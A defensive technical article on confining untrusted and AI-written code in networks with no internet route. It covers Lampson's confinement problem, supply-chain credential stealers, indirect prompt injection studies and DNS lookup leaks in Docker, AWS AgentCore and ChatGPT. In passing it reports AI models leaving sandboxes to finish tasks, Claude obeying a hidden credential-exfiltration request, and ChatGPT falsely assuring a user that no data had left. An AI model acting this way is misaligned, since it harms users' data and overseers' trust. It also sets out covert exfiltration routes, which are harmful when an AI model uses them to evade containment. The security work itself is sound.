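# Running untrusted code without internet access, and the gateways that let results out

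## Why untrusted code is run without internet access

Untrusted code is code that someone runs without assurance that it does only what they want. It may come from a stranger, an AI model, or a package (ready-made code that other programs install and reuse). Organisations that have to run such code often place it on a network with no route to the internet, mainly to stop it from sending the data it processes to someone not entitled to it, which security engineers call exfiltration. A trusted program or machine, the gateway, passes in what the code needs and passes out what it produces.

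Suppose a firm has a 10 GB table of customer data and lets an AI assistant write Python code and run it on the table. The environment where the code runs also contains a 256-bit secret key. The firm wants a chart and a 1 KB summary back. The summary is about ten million times smaller than the table, so no code could use it to get the whole table out. But the summary holds about 8,000 bits, enough to fit the key about thirty times.

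These sizes would hardly matter if the code had an open internet connection, because it could send both the table and the key to any server. Running the code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, does not change this. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, a post for the hosting company Vercel, points out that the code can send out what it can already read without breaking out of its machine.

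### Who might turn the code against the firm

The assistant's code will probably use packages, for instance to draw the chart, and most Python packages come from a public index called PyPI. *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of Microsoft's official package for building AI agents. PyPI quarantined the first, but the attacker then uploaded the second, all in about half an hour (Fadilpašić, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, 2026). The package still worked normally while the added code collected cloud credentials and sent them to an outside address.

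A month earlier the same thing had happened to LiteLLM, a package with about 23 million downloads a week that programs use to call AI models. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the malicious version was on PyPI for less than two hours. The attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials about four and a half hours after the first data left the victims' machines. In both cases the added code ran whenever Python started, even if the victim's program never used the package. The code collected secrets like the firm's key.

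The second danger comes from what the assistant reads, such as a document that explains the table's columns, or comments that customers have typed into the table. A language model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text. Planting instructions in that stream is called prompt injection, and it is "indirect" when the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that the model later reads. People already do this. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes a claimant in Connecticut who hid white text in his court filings telling any AI reviewer to side with him. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports phishing emails aimed at AI assistants as well as at people.

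Database software once had a similar weakness, which programmers can fix by separating commands from data. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because they don't inherently distinguish commands from data and only predict the next piece of text. He advises designers to assume that the model can be misled and to limit what the surrounding system can do.

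In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in files, settings and program output that agents met during 40 realistic tasks. Across 19 models without added defences, the attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs according to an AI judge, and 15.4% according to automatic checks for concrete traces. Newer models were not consistently safer. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 26.3% of the time, compared with 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 still finished the user's own task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so the firm could infer very little from receiving a good chart. These rates come from a bare test program that gives the model only a command line. When the team replayed successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, 102 of 456 succeeded again.

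Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports far lower figures for Claude Opus 4.7 in *How we contain Claude across products*. On an outside company's benchmark, single attempts succeeded about 0.1% of the time, rising to 5–6% after a hundred attempts that adapted to the model's replies. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Even a 0.1% success rate is a concern for a firm whose table contains text from many thousands of strangers.

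The third possible source of harm is the model itself, with no attacker involved. Anthropic writes that its models have occasionally left a restricted environment to complete a task. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, says AI agents caused real harm in the six weeks to the end of August 2026. In Anthropic's experience, better models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid.

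An honest employee can also introduce malicious instructions without knowing it. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting a prompt that hid a request to send out cloud credentials among routine steps. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the legitimate user, so the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only the environment can help in such a case, by blocking the outgoing connection regardless of intent and keeping credentials out of reach.

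### Why reading the code first is not enough

Somebody at the firm could read the assistant's code before it runs. This is worth doing for a page of Python, but people do it badly when they do it all day. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of permission requests, and paid less attention to each as the number grew. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by security testers at the chip maker NVIDIA, warns of the same habit. It also notes that an agent's own software can check a command before it starts, but can't monitor what happens once that command launches another program.

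Reading the Python code carefully would also not be enough, because the code depends on packages, and the published form of a package can differ from its public source code. ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* reports that the Japanese security company GMO Flatt compared the two for the malicious LiteLLM release and found three files in the download that were not in the source. Mozilla.ai's guide *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* tells developers to make the same comparison for their most important packages. The package's makers, LiteLLM (2026), state that their own release pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version, so its digital signature was valid and would not have warned users.

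Waiting to install new packages might have worked better than reading their code. GMO Flatt's product holds new packages back for three days, and the company says none of its users were harmed. But a delay only helps if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime, and it doesn't protect against code that an AI assistant has just written.

The firm also can't count on noticing a leak afterwards. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist then at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, pointed out in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) that a program that secretly passes on data generally leaves its user no evidence, unlike one that computes the wrong answer.

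### The confinement problem

Lampson's three-page note still supplies much of the vocabulary. A *customer* gives confidential data to a *service*, a program that belongs to someone else, its *owner*. The confinement problem is how to prevent the service, while it runs, from sending the data to anyone but its caller. Lampson wanted a method that would stop any program from leaking, even if some programs no longer worked under confinement. In the running example, the firm is the customer, the assistant's code with its packages is the service, and whoever planted the malicious part takes the owner's place.

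He listed seven ways a service might leak data and sorted them into three kinds. *Storage channels* are places the service can write to and an outsider can read. *Legitimate channels* are outputs the service is supposed to produce. *Covert channels* are paths nobody meant for communication. The right-hand column below applies his cases to the firm.

| Leak in Lampson's list | Kind of channel | Counterpart for the firm |
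|---|---|---|
| The service remembers data and hands it over when its owner next calls | Storage | An environment that the firm reuses for somebody else's job |
| It writes a permanent file in the owner's directory | Storage | An upload to an outside server |
| It writes a temporary file that the owner may read | Storage | A short-lived file in shared online storage |
| It sends a message to the owner's program | Storage | A direct internet connection |
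| It encodes data in the bill, of which the owner gets a copy | Legitimate | The chart and the summary |
| It exploits the system's rules about who may open a file at the same time | Storage | The visible state of any service shared with outsiders |
| It varies the load on the machine, which others can observe | Covert | The time the job takes |

Later writers classify these channels slightly differently. In the university lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Shmatikov counts file locks as covert channels and distinguishes covert channels from side channels, where a system leaks information without any sender intending it.

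Lampson then looked for a rule that would prevent every leak. If the service retains no data between calls, one rule is enough. He called it total isolation: "A confined program shall make no calls on any other program." He also described it as quite impractical. A program calls the operating system whenever it reads a file or requests memory, and the system also interrupts programs without being called, for instance to share the processor among them. Each of these interactions can carry a signal.

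His second rule, transitivity, is looser. A confined program may call another program that is trusted or also confined. The operating system then has to be trusted, and someone has to find and block every channel it offers. Lampson thought this was possible, but admitted that no rigorous method was likely to find all the channels in even a moderately complex system.

Lampson proposed masking the legitimate and covert channels that remain, which means the customer determines what goes into them. This works for a bill, since a customer who knows the price list can work out the amount herself. It fails for the firm's summary, because the firm would not need the code if it could write the summary in advance. Masking could still control the job's duration, but every job would have to take equally long. For customers who will tolerate some leakage, Lampson suggested a less demanding option, which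 is to limit how much a covert channel can carry.

In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) restates Lampson's setting for AI agents and argues that a limit on leaked information need not limit the harm, because a capable sender will use its few bits to leak whatever does the most damage. A single bit can reveal whether a particular customer is about to default on a loan. He contrasts this with ordinary programs, which he says don't favor a damaging fact over an arbitrary fragment of the record. The contrast seems too sharp, since the credential stealers of 2026 went straight for the keys and passwords that their human authors had chosen as targets. But the conclusion holds for the firm either way, because a 32-byte key may be worth more to a thief than most of the 10 GB.

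### Inner zone, gateway, outer zone

Total isolation would prevent the firm from seeing the code's results, such as a chart it had drawn. This is a simpler defect than the one that troubled Lampson. Disconnected environments therefore have gateways to carry results out.

Computers on a network exchange data in *packets*, small blocks that each carry a destination address. A *route* is a machine's record of where to send packets bound for a certain range of addresses, and a packet with no matching route goes no further. People and programs mostly use names rather than addresses, and the *Domain Name System* (DNS) translates the names into addresses. A *proxy* is a program that makes requests on behalf of another program, so that the other program never connects directly to the destination. Most web traffic is encrypted with *TLS*, which hides the content from machines along the way, although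 the opening messages commonly reveal the name of the site.

The inner zone is the network segment that contains the untrusted code, the customer table and the key. It has no route to the internet. The outer zone is any network with internet access, including the rest of the firm's office network. The gateway connects to both zones but forwards nothing between them automatically. When the assistant's code needs a charting package, it requests one from the gateway, which fetches an approved version or rejects the request. When the job ends, the code sends the chart and the summary to the gateway, which can inspect them before passing them to the firm.

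The gateway has to run where the untrusted code cannot alter it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands in a restricted environment called a sandbox and sends their network traffic through a proxy outside it. Anthropic says the restrictions also cover every program those commands start. Vercel likewise places its firewall on the host, outside the virtual machine. Both products allow connections to selected sites instead of blocking all traffic. Tuttle defends this compromise, arguing that complete disconnection makes many jobs impractical.

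In Lampson's terms, the gateway is a trusted program, and his transitivity rule applies to everything the code can reach through it. If the gateway lets the code talk to a package server that contacts the internet on request, the code regains some internet access.

### Three separate goals

People who ask for a "secure" environment may want to keep data in, keep harmful input out, or prevent damage inside it.

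Disconnection mainly helps prevent data theft. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder, whom Help Net Security interviewed about the Microsoft package, recommends using approved package copies and short-lived credentials, and blocking every unapproved outgoing connection. A malicious package would then have "very little to steal and nowhere to send it." A firm can leave even less to steal by keeping its keys outside the virtual machine. Tuttle describes a firewall that adds a credential to a request only after the request has left the virtual machine, so the code never holds the credential. This method can't protect data that the code has to read, such as a table.

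Disconnecting the inner zone from the internet keeps out only some harmful input. Code there cannot fetch more malware or receive commands from outside, both of which a component in the malicious LiteLLM release tried to do. But the package itself would have arrived through the gateway as an ordinary approved download, and planted instructions would have come in with the table. *L3M* (2026), a design for running AI agents, handles incoming material separately. When its main agent needs to know whether a public bug report concerns a certain fault, a temporary second agent reads the report instead. This second agent has no access to the network or project files and may answer only yes, no or unclear. Instructions hidden in the report can still take over the second agent, but they can change only which of the three answers it gives.

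Code inside the zone can do damage without a connection. If it has permission to write to the table, it can delete the table or alter a few thousand balances, and it can draw a false chart from correct data. Of the 56 attack scenarios that Nguyen and colleagues built, 11 aim at exfiltration, while the others do such things as corrupt files, create administrator accounts or switch off safeguards. Anthropic therefore pairs its network limits with limits on which files a program may touch. It argues that both are needed, because an agent free to change system files could break out of the sandbox and regain network access. To protect the table, the firm gives the code a copy and keeps the original somewhere else.

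## How the route to the internet is removed

Suppose one of the packages that draw the firm's chart is malicious and tries to send the 256-bit key to a server on the internet. On an ordinary machine, the program requests a connection to the server's address from the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. The kernel has no specific route to that address, so it uses the *default route*, which covers all other addresses, and sends a packet through a *network interface*, the real or simulated card that connects a machine to a network. If the machine is a virtual one in a cloud, the packet then passes through the *host*, the physical computer underneath, and the cloud provider's network, which has its own routes, before reaching the internet.

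An administrator can block the packet at any of these points. The designs differ in what enforces the block, whether the code could undo it, and what the code can still reach.

### Proxy settings

The weakest measure is to name a proxy in environment variables, which are short text settings a program inherits from whatever started it. Many programs that fetch web pages read these variables and send their requests to that proxy. But the variables don't block any packets, and a program can ignore them. If they are the only restriction, the malicious package opens a direct connection and sends the key out as before.

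The same variables are harmless when a separate rule blocks direct connections. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* documents Hawk, a platform the research organisation uses to test AI agents. When Hawk limits a sandbox to named sites, it sets the variables only to help programs find the proxy. A rule outside the sandbox blocks direct connections, so a program that ignores the variables can't reach even the named sites.

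### A cloud subnet with no way out

A cloud provider can stop the packet at the edge of the customer's network. Backes, Bayless and colleagues give an example in *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*. A private network on AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has two subnets, or ranges of addresses. The "Web" subnet has a route to an *internet gateway*, AWS's name for the exit to the internet. This gateway has no part in approving results. The "Database" subnet has only local routes. If the firm's virtual machine were in the Database subnet, the packet would leave the machine but not AWS's network.

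Code that takes over the whole virtual machine still can't change the subnet's routes unless it finds credentials for the firm's AWS account. But it can try to reach every other machine in the private network, including those in the Web subnet. Routing can't prevent this, because AWS route tables normally can't redirect packets bound for a local address, as *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths* (Bayless, Backes et al.) explains. The firm therefore needs firewall rules as well. METR has a standing rule that blocks its sandboxes from reaching the main private network and two local addresses where AWS provides machine settings and credentials.

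AWS notes that a route to an internet gateway can also be indirect, running through an address translator, a firewall or a connection to another network. An administrator who looks only for an entry that names the internet gateway could miss an indirect route.

### Filters on the host

Most untrusted code today runs in *containers*, groups of processes that share the host's kernel but have their own view of files and network. Kubernetes, a system that runs containers on many machines, calls a set of containers with one network address a *pod*. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, pods can open any outgoing connection by default. An administrator can block these connections with a default-deny egress policy, which applies to all pods in a group and permits no destinations. Outgoing packets still have a route, but a filter drops them.

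Kubernetes itself only stores the policy. A separate network plugin has to enforce it, and if the plugin doesn't support policies, creating one has no effect. For example, Virtuozzo's *Using network policies in Kubernetes* states that the standard plugin in its clusters up to version 1.29 did not allow policies.

The code can't alter the policy unless it has credentials for Kubernetes' management interface. Even so, a working policy leaves several paths open, at least as of version 1.35:

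- A pod can always exchange traffic with its own node.
- The guarantee covers only TCP, UDP and SCTP, the protocols that carry nearly all application data. For others, such as the one behind the `ping` command, each plugin behaves in its own way.
- Policies add up. If another policy permits a destination, the deny-all policy doesn't remove it.
- Pods that use their node's network directly usually escape the policies.
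- Denying outgoing connections leaves incoming ones alone, and the replies to those carry data out. Blocking them takes a second rule.

Docker, a program that runs containers on a single machine, can create an "internal" network whose containers have no default route, so the kernel has nowhere to send packets bound for the internet. Firewall rules also drop all traffic to and from other networks, and they still apply if the code gains enough privilege to add a route. The containers can still reach each other, the host's address on that network, and any host service that accepts connections there.

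The internal mark restricts only the network it is set on, so a container on that network can still reach the internet through another one. Docker's *Networking overview* describes a container that joins an internal network and one with external access at the same time. A dual-homed gateway gets its two interfaces this way. If an administrator connects the container with the customer table to both networks, that container can reach the internet again.

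A similar problem can arise in Hawk, METR's platform, because it grants internet access to a whole sandbox, which may contain several containers. If one container is configured for internet access and another only for an internal network, Hawk rejects the configuration instead of silently connecting both to the internet.

### No network interface

Linux can give a group of processes its own *network namespace*, a private set of interfaces, routes and firewall rules. Linux man-pages' *network_namespaces(7)* explains that a physical interface can be in only one namespace at a time. Docker uses network namespaces to isolate containers that need no network. According to Docker's *None network driver*, the only interface inside such a container is *loopback*, through which a machine talks to itself. When the malicious package tries to open its connection, the kernel finds no route, and the attempt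 fails before any packet leaves.

The code could try to get around this by joining a namespace that has a real network interface. According to the Linux man page *setns(2)*, the process would need CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a powerful administrator privilege, both in its current user namespace and in the user namespace that owns the target. Being administrator inside a container is normally not enough, unless someone started the container with the host's privileges.

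Paths that don't depend on the network still work, such as a folder that the container shares with its host. The gateway can collect the chart through one of these. On Hawk, for instance, the trusted test program runs commands and reads files in every container through Kubernetes' management interface, which the network rules don't affect.

The names of these settings can mislead, because the same setting can work differently on different systems. `network_mode: none` removes the network interface when Docker runs the container, but on Kubernetes, Hawk turns the same line into a deny-all filter. METR warns its users not to assume that the guarantees carry over from one system to another.

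A virtual machine can go further, because it has its own kernel. If the firm gives it no network card, even code that takes over this kernel has no device to send through. AWS's Nitro Enclaves, for example, have no external network, only a local *socket* (a two-way data connection) to the machine that started them. In its strictest setting, METR can likewise run code in what it calls a Nitro Sandbox, which by default has no card if the task needs no network. Without a card, the machine doesn't get the time from AWS, so its clock is not kept accurate.

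A program on the host can still give limited internet access to a virtual machine that has no network card. In another of METR's modes, a relay inside the virtual machine carries each connection to a proxy outside it. The host answers the machine's address lookups with placeholders, so the machine never receives a real internet address. The code can make only the connections that the proxy accepts.

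### No network function

Some platforms run code in an *isolate*, a compartment inside a running program (the runtime), where the code can use only the functions that the runtime offers. Cloudflare, which runs customers' code on its own servers, lets developers cut off untrusted code in isolates by setting the outbound option to null. According to Cloudflare's *Egress control*, the two functions that open connections then throw an exception, so any attempt to connect ends inside the runtime.

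The program that loads the untrusted code chooses this setting, and the code can't change it. The code keeps only its *bindings*, objects the loader gives it, such as access to one database. Cloudflare calls this the most secure design, but it may break existing libraries that expect to make web requests. A binding to a service with internet access would also give the code back some internet access.

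### Ranking the designs

The *agent sandbox taxonomy* rates the strength of each of a sandbox's controls from 0 to 4. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, explains the levels. At level 0, nothing is enforced. At level 1, there is a rule, such as proxy variables, but the program can ignore it. At level 2, the program can't get around the rule from inside the sandbox, but an operator could reconfigure it. At level 3, the kernel enforces a rule that nobody can reverse once it applies. At level 4, the resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox, as when there is no network device.

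The table orders the designs from weakest to strongest by roughly this standard.

| Design | Who enforces it | What the code would need to change it | What stays reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy variables only | Nobody | Nothing, it can ignore them | The whole internet |
| Kubernetes default-deny egress | The network plugin | Kubernetes credentials | Its own node, perhaps some minor protocols |
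| Docker internal network | The host's kernel, as Docker configures it | Control of the host | Containers on the same network, some host services |
| Cloud subnet without a way out | The cloud provider | Cloud account credentials | Other machines in the private network |
| Isolate with null outbound setting | The language runtime | A fault in the runtime | The bindings it receives |
| Container with only loopback | The host's kernel | Privileges on the host or a kernel fault | Shared files and local sockets |
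| Virtual machine without a network card | The software that runs virtual machines | A fault in that software | The program at the other end of the host socket |

The filters and missing routes in the middle of the table belong at level 2, because an operator can reverse them with one edit. The isolate is harder to place because it has no working network function, but its strength depends on the runtime, a large and complicated program.

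The last two designs both reach level 4, but the container is weaker because it shares a kernel with its host and the virtual machine does not. The taxonomy rates separation from the host as its own layer. According to the TechRadar article, the test for data exfiltration requires a score of at least 2 for files, network and credentials but does not include that layer, so a container could pass even if the code can break out of it. The article also says that most of the published product scores come from reading documentation, not from trying the products.

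### Deny-all settings in sandbox products

A firm that rents sandboxes from a provider sees only a setting for internet access, so it has to know what that setting does. E2B and Vercel both start sandboxes with full internet access. E2B's off switch works like a rule denying all addresses. The deny-all mode in Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* blocks all outgoing traffic, including DNS lookups.

Vercel and E2B handle empty policies and conflicting rules differently. At Vercel, an empty policy blocks everything. At E2B, updating a running sandbox with an empty set of rules clears the existing ones, which presumably restores the open default. When rules conflict, E2B follows the one that allows traffic, while Vercel follows the one that denies it. So if the firm denies all traffic at E2B but leaves an old allow rule in the same set, the traffic that rule covers can still get through.

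Both products let the firm change the rules from outside while the sandbox is running. Vercel suggests starting with internet access, fetching what the job needs, and closing access before the untrusted process starts. The firm should add the customer table and the key only after closing access, because a malicious package like those of 2026 could already be active during setup.

### The boundary between the code and its host

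These measures limit what the code can do from inside its environment. If it breaks out into the host, it can use the host's connections. A container with no network interface gives little protection on a developer's laptop if the code can escape and use the laptop's Wi-Fi.

Containers provide weaker isolation because they share the host's kernel, and Docker's *What is Sandbox Security?* warns that kernel vulnerabilities bypass all controls. One remedy is gVisor, which sits between a container and the kernel and handles most requests itself. It also has its own networking code, and gVisor's *Networking* notes that the container's loopback runs entirely inside the sandbox. A virtual machine with its own kernel is a stronger remedy.

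Neither helps if a firm wrongly assumes it is turned on. At Hawk's standard level, if a container's author doesn't specify a runtime, the container runs directly on the node's kernel unless the operator has changed the default. METR tells users to check the final configuration before assuming gVisor is active.

Virtual machine boundaries can fail too. AI Engineer's *sandboxes and execution isolation* advises designers to list the faults that could still defeat a boundary, including those in the virtual machine software, the management system and the hardware.

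If the firm cuts the route in two places, it depends less on any one boundary. When the container has no network interface and its host is in a subnet with no route out, code that escapes the container is still in the inner zone. To get further, it would need a second fault or a credential on the host. The firm therefore has good reason to keep the cut in the cloud network even when the sandbox's own cut is stronger.

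### Why jobs need separating from each other

Suppose the firm runs a second job next to the first. This one has internet access, which it uses to download exchange rates from a public website, but it holds no customer data. If the two jobs can exchange data, the first can pass the table to the second, which sends it out, even though each job looks safe on its own. Lampson's transitivity rule forbids this because the second job is neither trusted nor confined.

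Jobs without internet access also need to be separated from each other. A neighbouring job may belong to another customer or contain another customer's secrets, and a malicious package in one job could read or corrupt whatever it can reach. In a test of an AI agent, the neighbouring container may hold the answers, and METR recommends giving it no network at all.

An internal Docker network doesn't provide this separation because it lets its containers talk to each other, so the firm would need a separate network for every job. Hawk gives each run of a test its own label, and its rules let a pod contact only pods with the same label. METR points out that these rules apply to the traffic a pod sends. The sandboxes share an area of the cluster that is not itself a boundary, so users shouldn't assume that anything besides these rules separates the sandboxes from other programs there.

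Each job should start in a fresh environment, because if the firm reuses one, a file that one job leaves behind can reach the next. Jobs on the same physical machine may also be able to signal to each other through shared hardware, which network rules don't cover.

### Probing from inside

The obvious way to check that the internet route is gone is to start a harmless program in the inner zone and have it try to reach the internet. This tests the running system, including whether the network plugin enforces its policies. METR does not yet run such a probe automatically before a sensitive test. Instead, it asks users to check that the final configuration lists only the destinations they intended. This takes some care because, when Hawk's proxy serves the sandbox, the usual list of permitted sites is empty and the actual list is elsewhere.

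Testing only whether a connection opens can wrongly suggest that the sandbox has internet access. E2B's firewall has to accept a connection before it can check whether the destination is allowed, so a blocked attempt looks successful from inside the sandbox even though nothing reaches the destination. E2B recommends checking for a real reply from the destination, such as a web status code. METR describes the same effect in one of its modes, where a scan shows every port as open. Probing a server that the firm controls, and checking there for anything that arrives, would be safer still.

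False reassurance is the more serious problem. A probe checks only the destinations and protocols it tries, and only at that moment. TCP over IPv4 alone has 2³² addresses with 2¹⁶ ports each, or about 280 trillion combinations, so a full scan at a million attempts a second would take almost nine years. A few attempts are enough to find a wide-open route, but they will probably miss an old exception for a single server, and they can't detect that a sandbox was briefly unprotected before they started.

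### Analysing the configuration

Automated reachability analysis sends no packets, so it avoids the problem of having too many to test. Backes and colleagues built Tiros, a tool that does this for AWS. It combines more than 240 rules describing how AWS's network components behave with a snapshot of the customer's network and a question about it. The firm would ask whether any packet can get from the virtual machine to an internet gateway.

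Tiros can represent the network as a graph. The points are components such as interfaces, subnets and route tables, and the links are steps that a packet might take between them. It treats the fields of the packet's header as unknowns: the protocol (8 bits), two addresses (32 bits each) and two port numbers (16 bits each). Each link has conditions that a packet must meet. For example, a packet can pass from an interface into its subnet only if its source address is the interface's own.

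Let *G(h)* be the graph with only those links that accept a packet with header *h*. The virtual machine can reach the internet if *G(h)* contains a path from it to the internet gateway for at least one *h*. A constraint solver searches for such an *h*. If it proves that none exists, it has ruled out all 2¹⁰⁴ (about 2 × 10³¹) possible headers at once. Some components rewrite the header, so the tool adds copies of the graph for them, each with its own header.

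This is fast enough for everyday use. On 10,000 randomly chosen customer networks from December 2018, the faster of two solvers typically took 1.4 seconds and at most 2.6 seconds. On artificial networks, it could usually handle 100,000 virtual machines. But on one type of network with very many possible paths, it took almost an hour for 10,000 machines, while the other solver took 81 seconds. The hedge fund Bridgewater used a tool built on Tiros to check new network designs for exfiltration paths before deploying them.

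In their later paper, Bayless and colleagues added a feature for cases where no path exists. The tool shows a path that would work if the customer changed certain settings, and lists those settings. In one example, a machine has no public address and a firewall rule rejects its traffic to the internet, so someone would have to change both. The feature helps customers repair connections they want, but the firm could also use it to check how easily a blocked connection could be opened by mistake. If the list has only one item, a single mistaken edit would open the inner zone. A longer list doesn't rule this out, because some other path might need only one change.

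Bayless and colleagues say that Tiros will find any path that exists within the part of AWS networking that it models, so the firm can't rely on it to rule out paths outside that part. AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works*, from the documentation for its European cloud, states that Reachability Analyzer covers only IPv4, the older and still common form of internet address. It also ignores firewall rules based on lists of domain names, and copies of traffic that the network sends elsewhere for monitoring.

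AWS also has a broader tool, Network Access Analyzer, which looks for all paths of a certain kind instead of one between two chosen points. According to AWS's *How Network Access Analyzer works* (2026), it too is limited to IPv4 and doesn't report paths through other accounts or regions. It doesn't evaluate network firewall rules, so it may report paths that those rules block. The IPv4 limit could matter most to the firm, because AWS has a special exit for outgoing IPv6 traffic. AWS's *Assess impact of VPC BPA and monitor VPC BPA* warns that the tool can't show traffic through that exit, so a subnet could pass the analysis and still have a route to the internet.

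Both tools also assume that AWS's network does what its settings prescribe, and neither examines the container networks inside a virtual machine. A few probes, including some over IPv6, would cover part of this gap. Neither the tools nor the probes deal well with a machine that has legitimate connections on both sides. The broader tool can't trace paths through customers' machines that forward packets themselves. It would also miss a program that accepts a request in the inner zone and makes a new one outside, because such a program doesn't forward packets. A probe would find the program only if it sent the right kind of request.

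## Name lookup and other services that still reach outside

A DNS resolver is the most common program that accepts a request in the inner zone and makes a new one outside. Almost every network has one, because programs refer to other machines by name. If the resolver can send queries to the internet, untrusted code can pass information out through it without itself sending any packets across the boundary.

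### How a lookup leaves the zone

Suppose the malicious charting package asks for the address of `shop.example.com`. The question passes through several machines:

1. The package hands the name to the operating system, which sends it to the resolver listed in the machine's settings. In a cloud or container network, the platform usually runs this resolver.
2. If the resolver has answered the same question recently, it returns the stored answer and nothing leaves the network.
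3. Otherwise it works through the name from right to left. A root server refers it to the servers for `.com`, and one of those refers it to the server for `example.com`.
4. The server for `example.com`, called the *authoritative server*, receives the full name and sends back an address, which the resolver passes on to the package.

Whoever registers a domain decides who runs its authoritative server, and registering one costs a few dollars. The package's code determines which name is looked up, and the domain's owner can see that name, so the lookup itself sends the owner a small message, whatever the answer. The owner also chooses the answer, so messages can travel in both directions.

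DNS allows names of up to 253 characters, so one lookup can carry the firm's 32-byte key, while the 10 GB table would take at least 40 million lookups. The firm would probably notice 40 million lookups in the resolver's records, but it would almost certainly miss the single lookup carrying the key.

Many inner zones have a local resolver that answers queries about the zone's own machines and forwards all others to a second resolver elsewhere in the firm. The local resolver needs no route to the internet, only a connection to the second resolver, which has one. Outside lookups would therefore still work even if an administrator checked every machine in the inner zone and found none with internet access.

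The cloud subnet with no way out can have the same gap. Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, describes running code in a private AWS network that had no internet gateway, no address translator and no other route outside. The code could still look up Google's address, but its attempt to connect timed out. AWS's standard resolver looks up any public name, whether or not the customer's network has a route outside. Gebala did not send data to a server of his own, but other researchers had already done so from a different mode of the same product.

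### Three products that left lookups open

Docker's internal networks had a flaw that could let name lookups reach outside, which its maintainers disclosed and fixed in March 2024 as CVE-2024-29018. Docker runs its own small resolver to answer containers' lookups. On an internal network, this resolver should not have forwarded lookups for outside names. But on hosts that ran their own resolver locally, as many Linux machines do, Docker forwarded them from the host's network, which usually had internet access. Since the fix, Docker no longer forwards lookups from containers that have only internal networks.

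The gap in Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter lasted longer, partly because AWS decided for a time that it was not a fault. The service runs code written by AI agents, with each session in a small virtual machine. AWS advertised its "sandbox" mode as "complete isolation with no external access". On 1 September 2025, the security company BeyondTrust (2026) reported to AWS that code in this mode could look up public domain names. BeyondTrust later showed that an outsider could use these lookups to send commands into the sandbox and get data back. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, reported the same gap in November.

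AWS reproduced BeyondTrust's first report within three days and deployed a fix on 1 November. It then withdrew the fix because of unspecified "other factors". In December, it told BeyondTrust that it would change the documentation instead. The Hacker News reported in March 2026 that AWS considered the behaviour intended.

AWS gave the sandbox a resolver because customers wanted sandboxed code to read and write files in S3, its storage service. Programs find S3 by name, so some lookups had to work. But the resolver answered for every name on the internet, which S3 access didn't require. AWS's eventual fix kept S3 working while refusing outside names.

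AWS has changed its description of the mode. According to Unit 42, AWS first amended its developer guide to say that the code could reach S3 and "perform DNS resolution". In May 2026, AWS's *Resource management* described the mode as providing "limited external network access to AWS services" and mentioned S3 but not DNS resolution.

BeyondTrust dates the lasting fix to 15 April 2026, a month after it published its findings and seven and a half months after the first report. Gebala believes that AWS had already tightened the mode by 7 April, when Unit 42 published. When he tested it on 26 April, AWS's names resolved but Google's and GitHub's did not, which confirms the fix but not its date. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* also reports that AWS has closed the gap.

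During that time, AWS advised customers who needed complete isolation to use "VPC mode", which connects the code to a private network that the customer configures. Gebala could look up Google in this mode. AWS also recommended adding a DNS firewall, and without one, a customer who switched would still have had the same gap. By the end of April, AWS had fixed the sandbox, so VPC mode without a firewall was the leakier choice for lookups.

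The misleading label probably increased the possible damage. Unit 42 points out that customers who trust a sandbox often give it powerful credentials they would never give to code with internet access. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter kit could read every S3 bucket in the customer's account and every password in its secrets store. Code with that role could have sent out far more than the file it was analysing.

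ChatGPT had a similar gap. It can run Python on uploaded files in a container that OpenAI described as unable to make direct outgoing requests. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that direct connections did fail but name lookups still worked. A malicious prompt, which a user might copy from a website as a productivity tip, could make the container leak parts of the conversation.

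ChatGPT normally shows users what it is about to send to an outside service and asks for their approval. It did not ask before these lookups, because the model treated the container as unable to send anything and so did not classify them as a transfer. The approval step therefore failed along with the isolation it depended on. In one demonstration, the researchers uploaded a patient's laboratory results and asked whether the data had been sent anywhere. ChatGPT answered that it had not, while the researchers' server was receiving the patient's identity and the medical assessment.

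OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone exploited the gap maliciously. This is only mildly reassuring, because a user whose data leaked this way would have seen nothing unusual.

An ordinary probe could have missed all three gaps. In BeyondTrust's first test, the sandboxed program reported that it could not connect, but its DNS query had already reached the researchers' server. A probe should therefore also look up a name in a domain the firm owns, so the firm can check whether the query reached the domain's authoritative server. The name has to be new each time, because a cached answer would keep the query from reaching that server and hide the gap.

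### Four ways to close the gap

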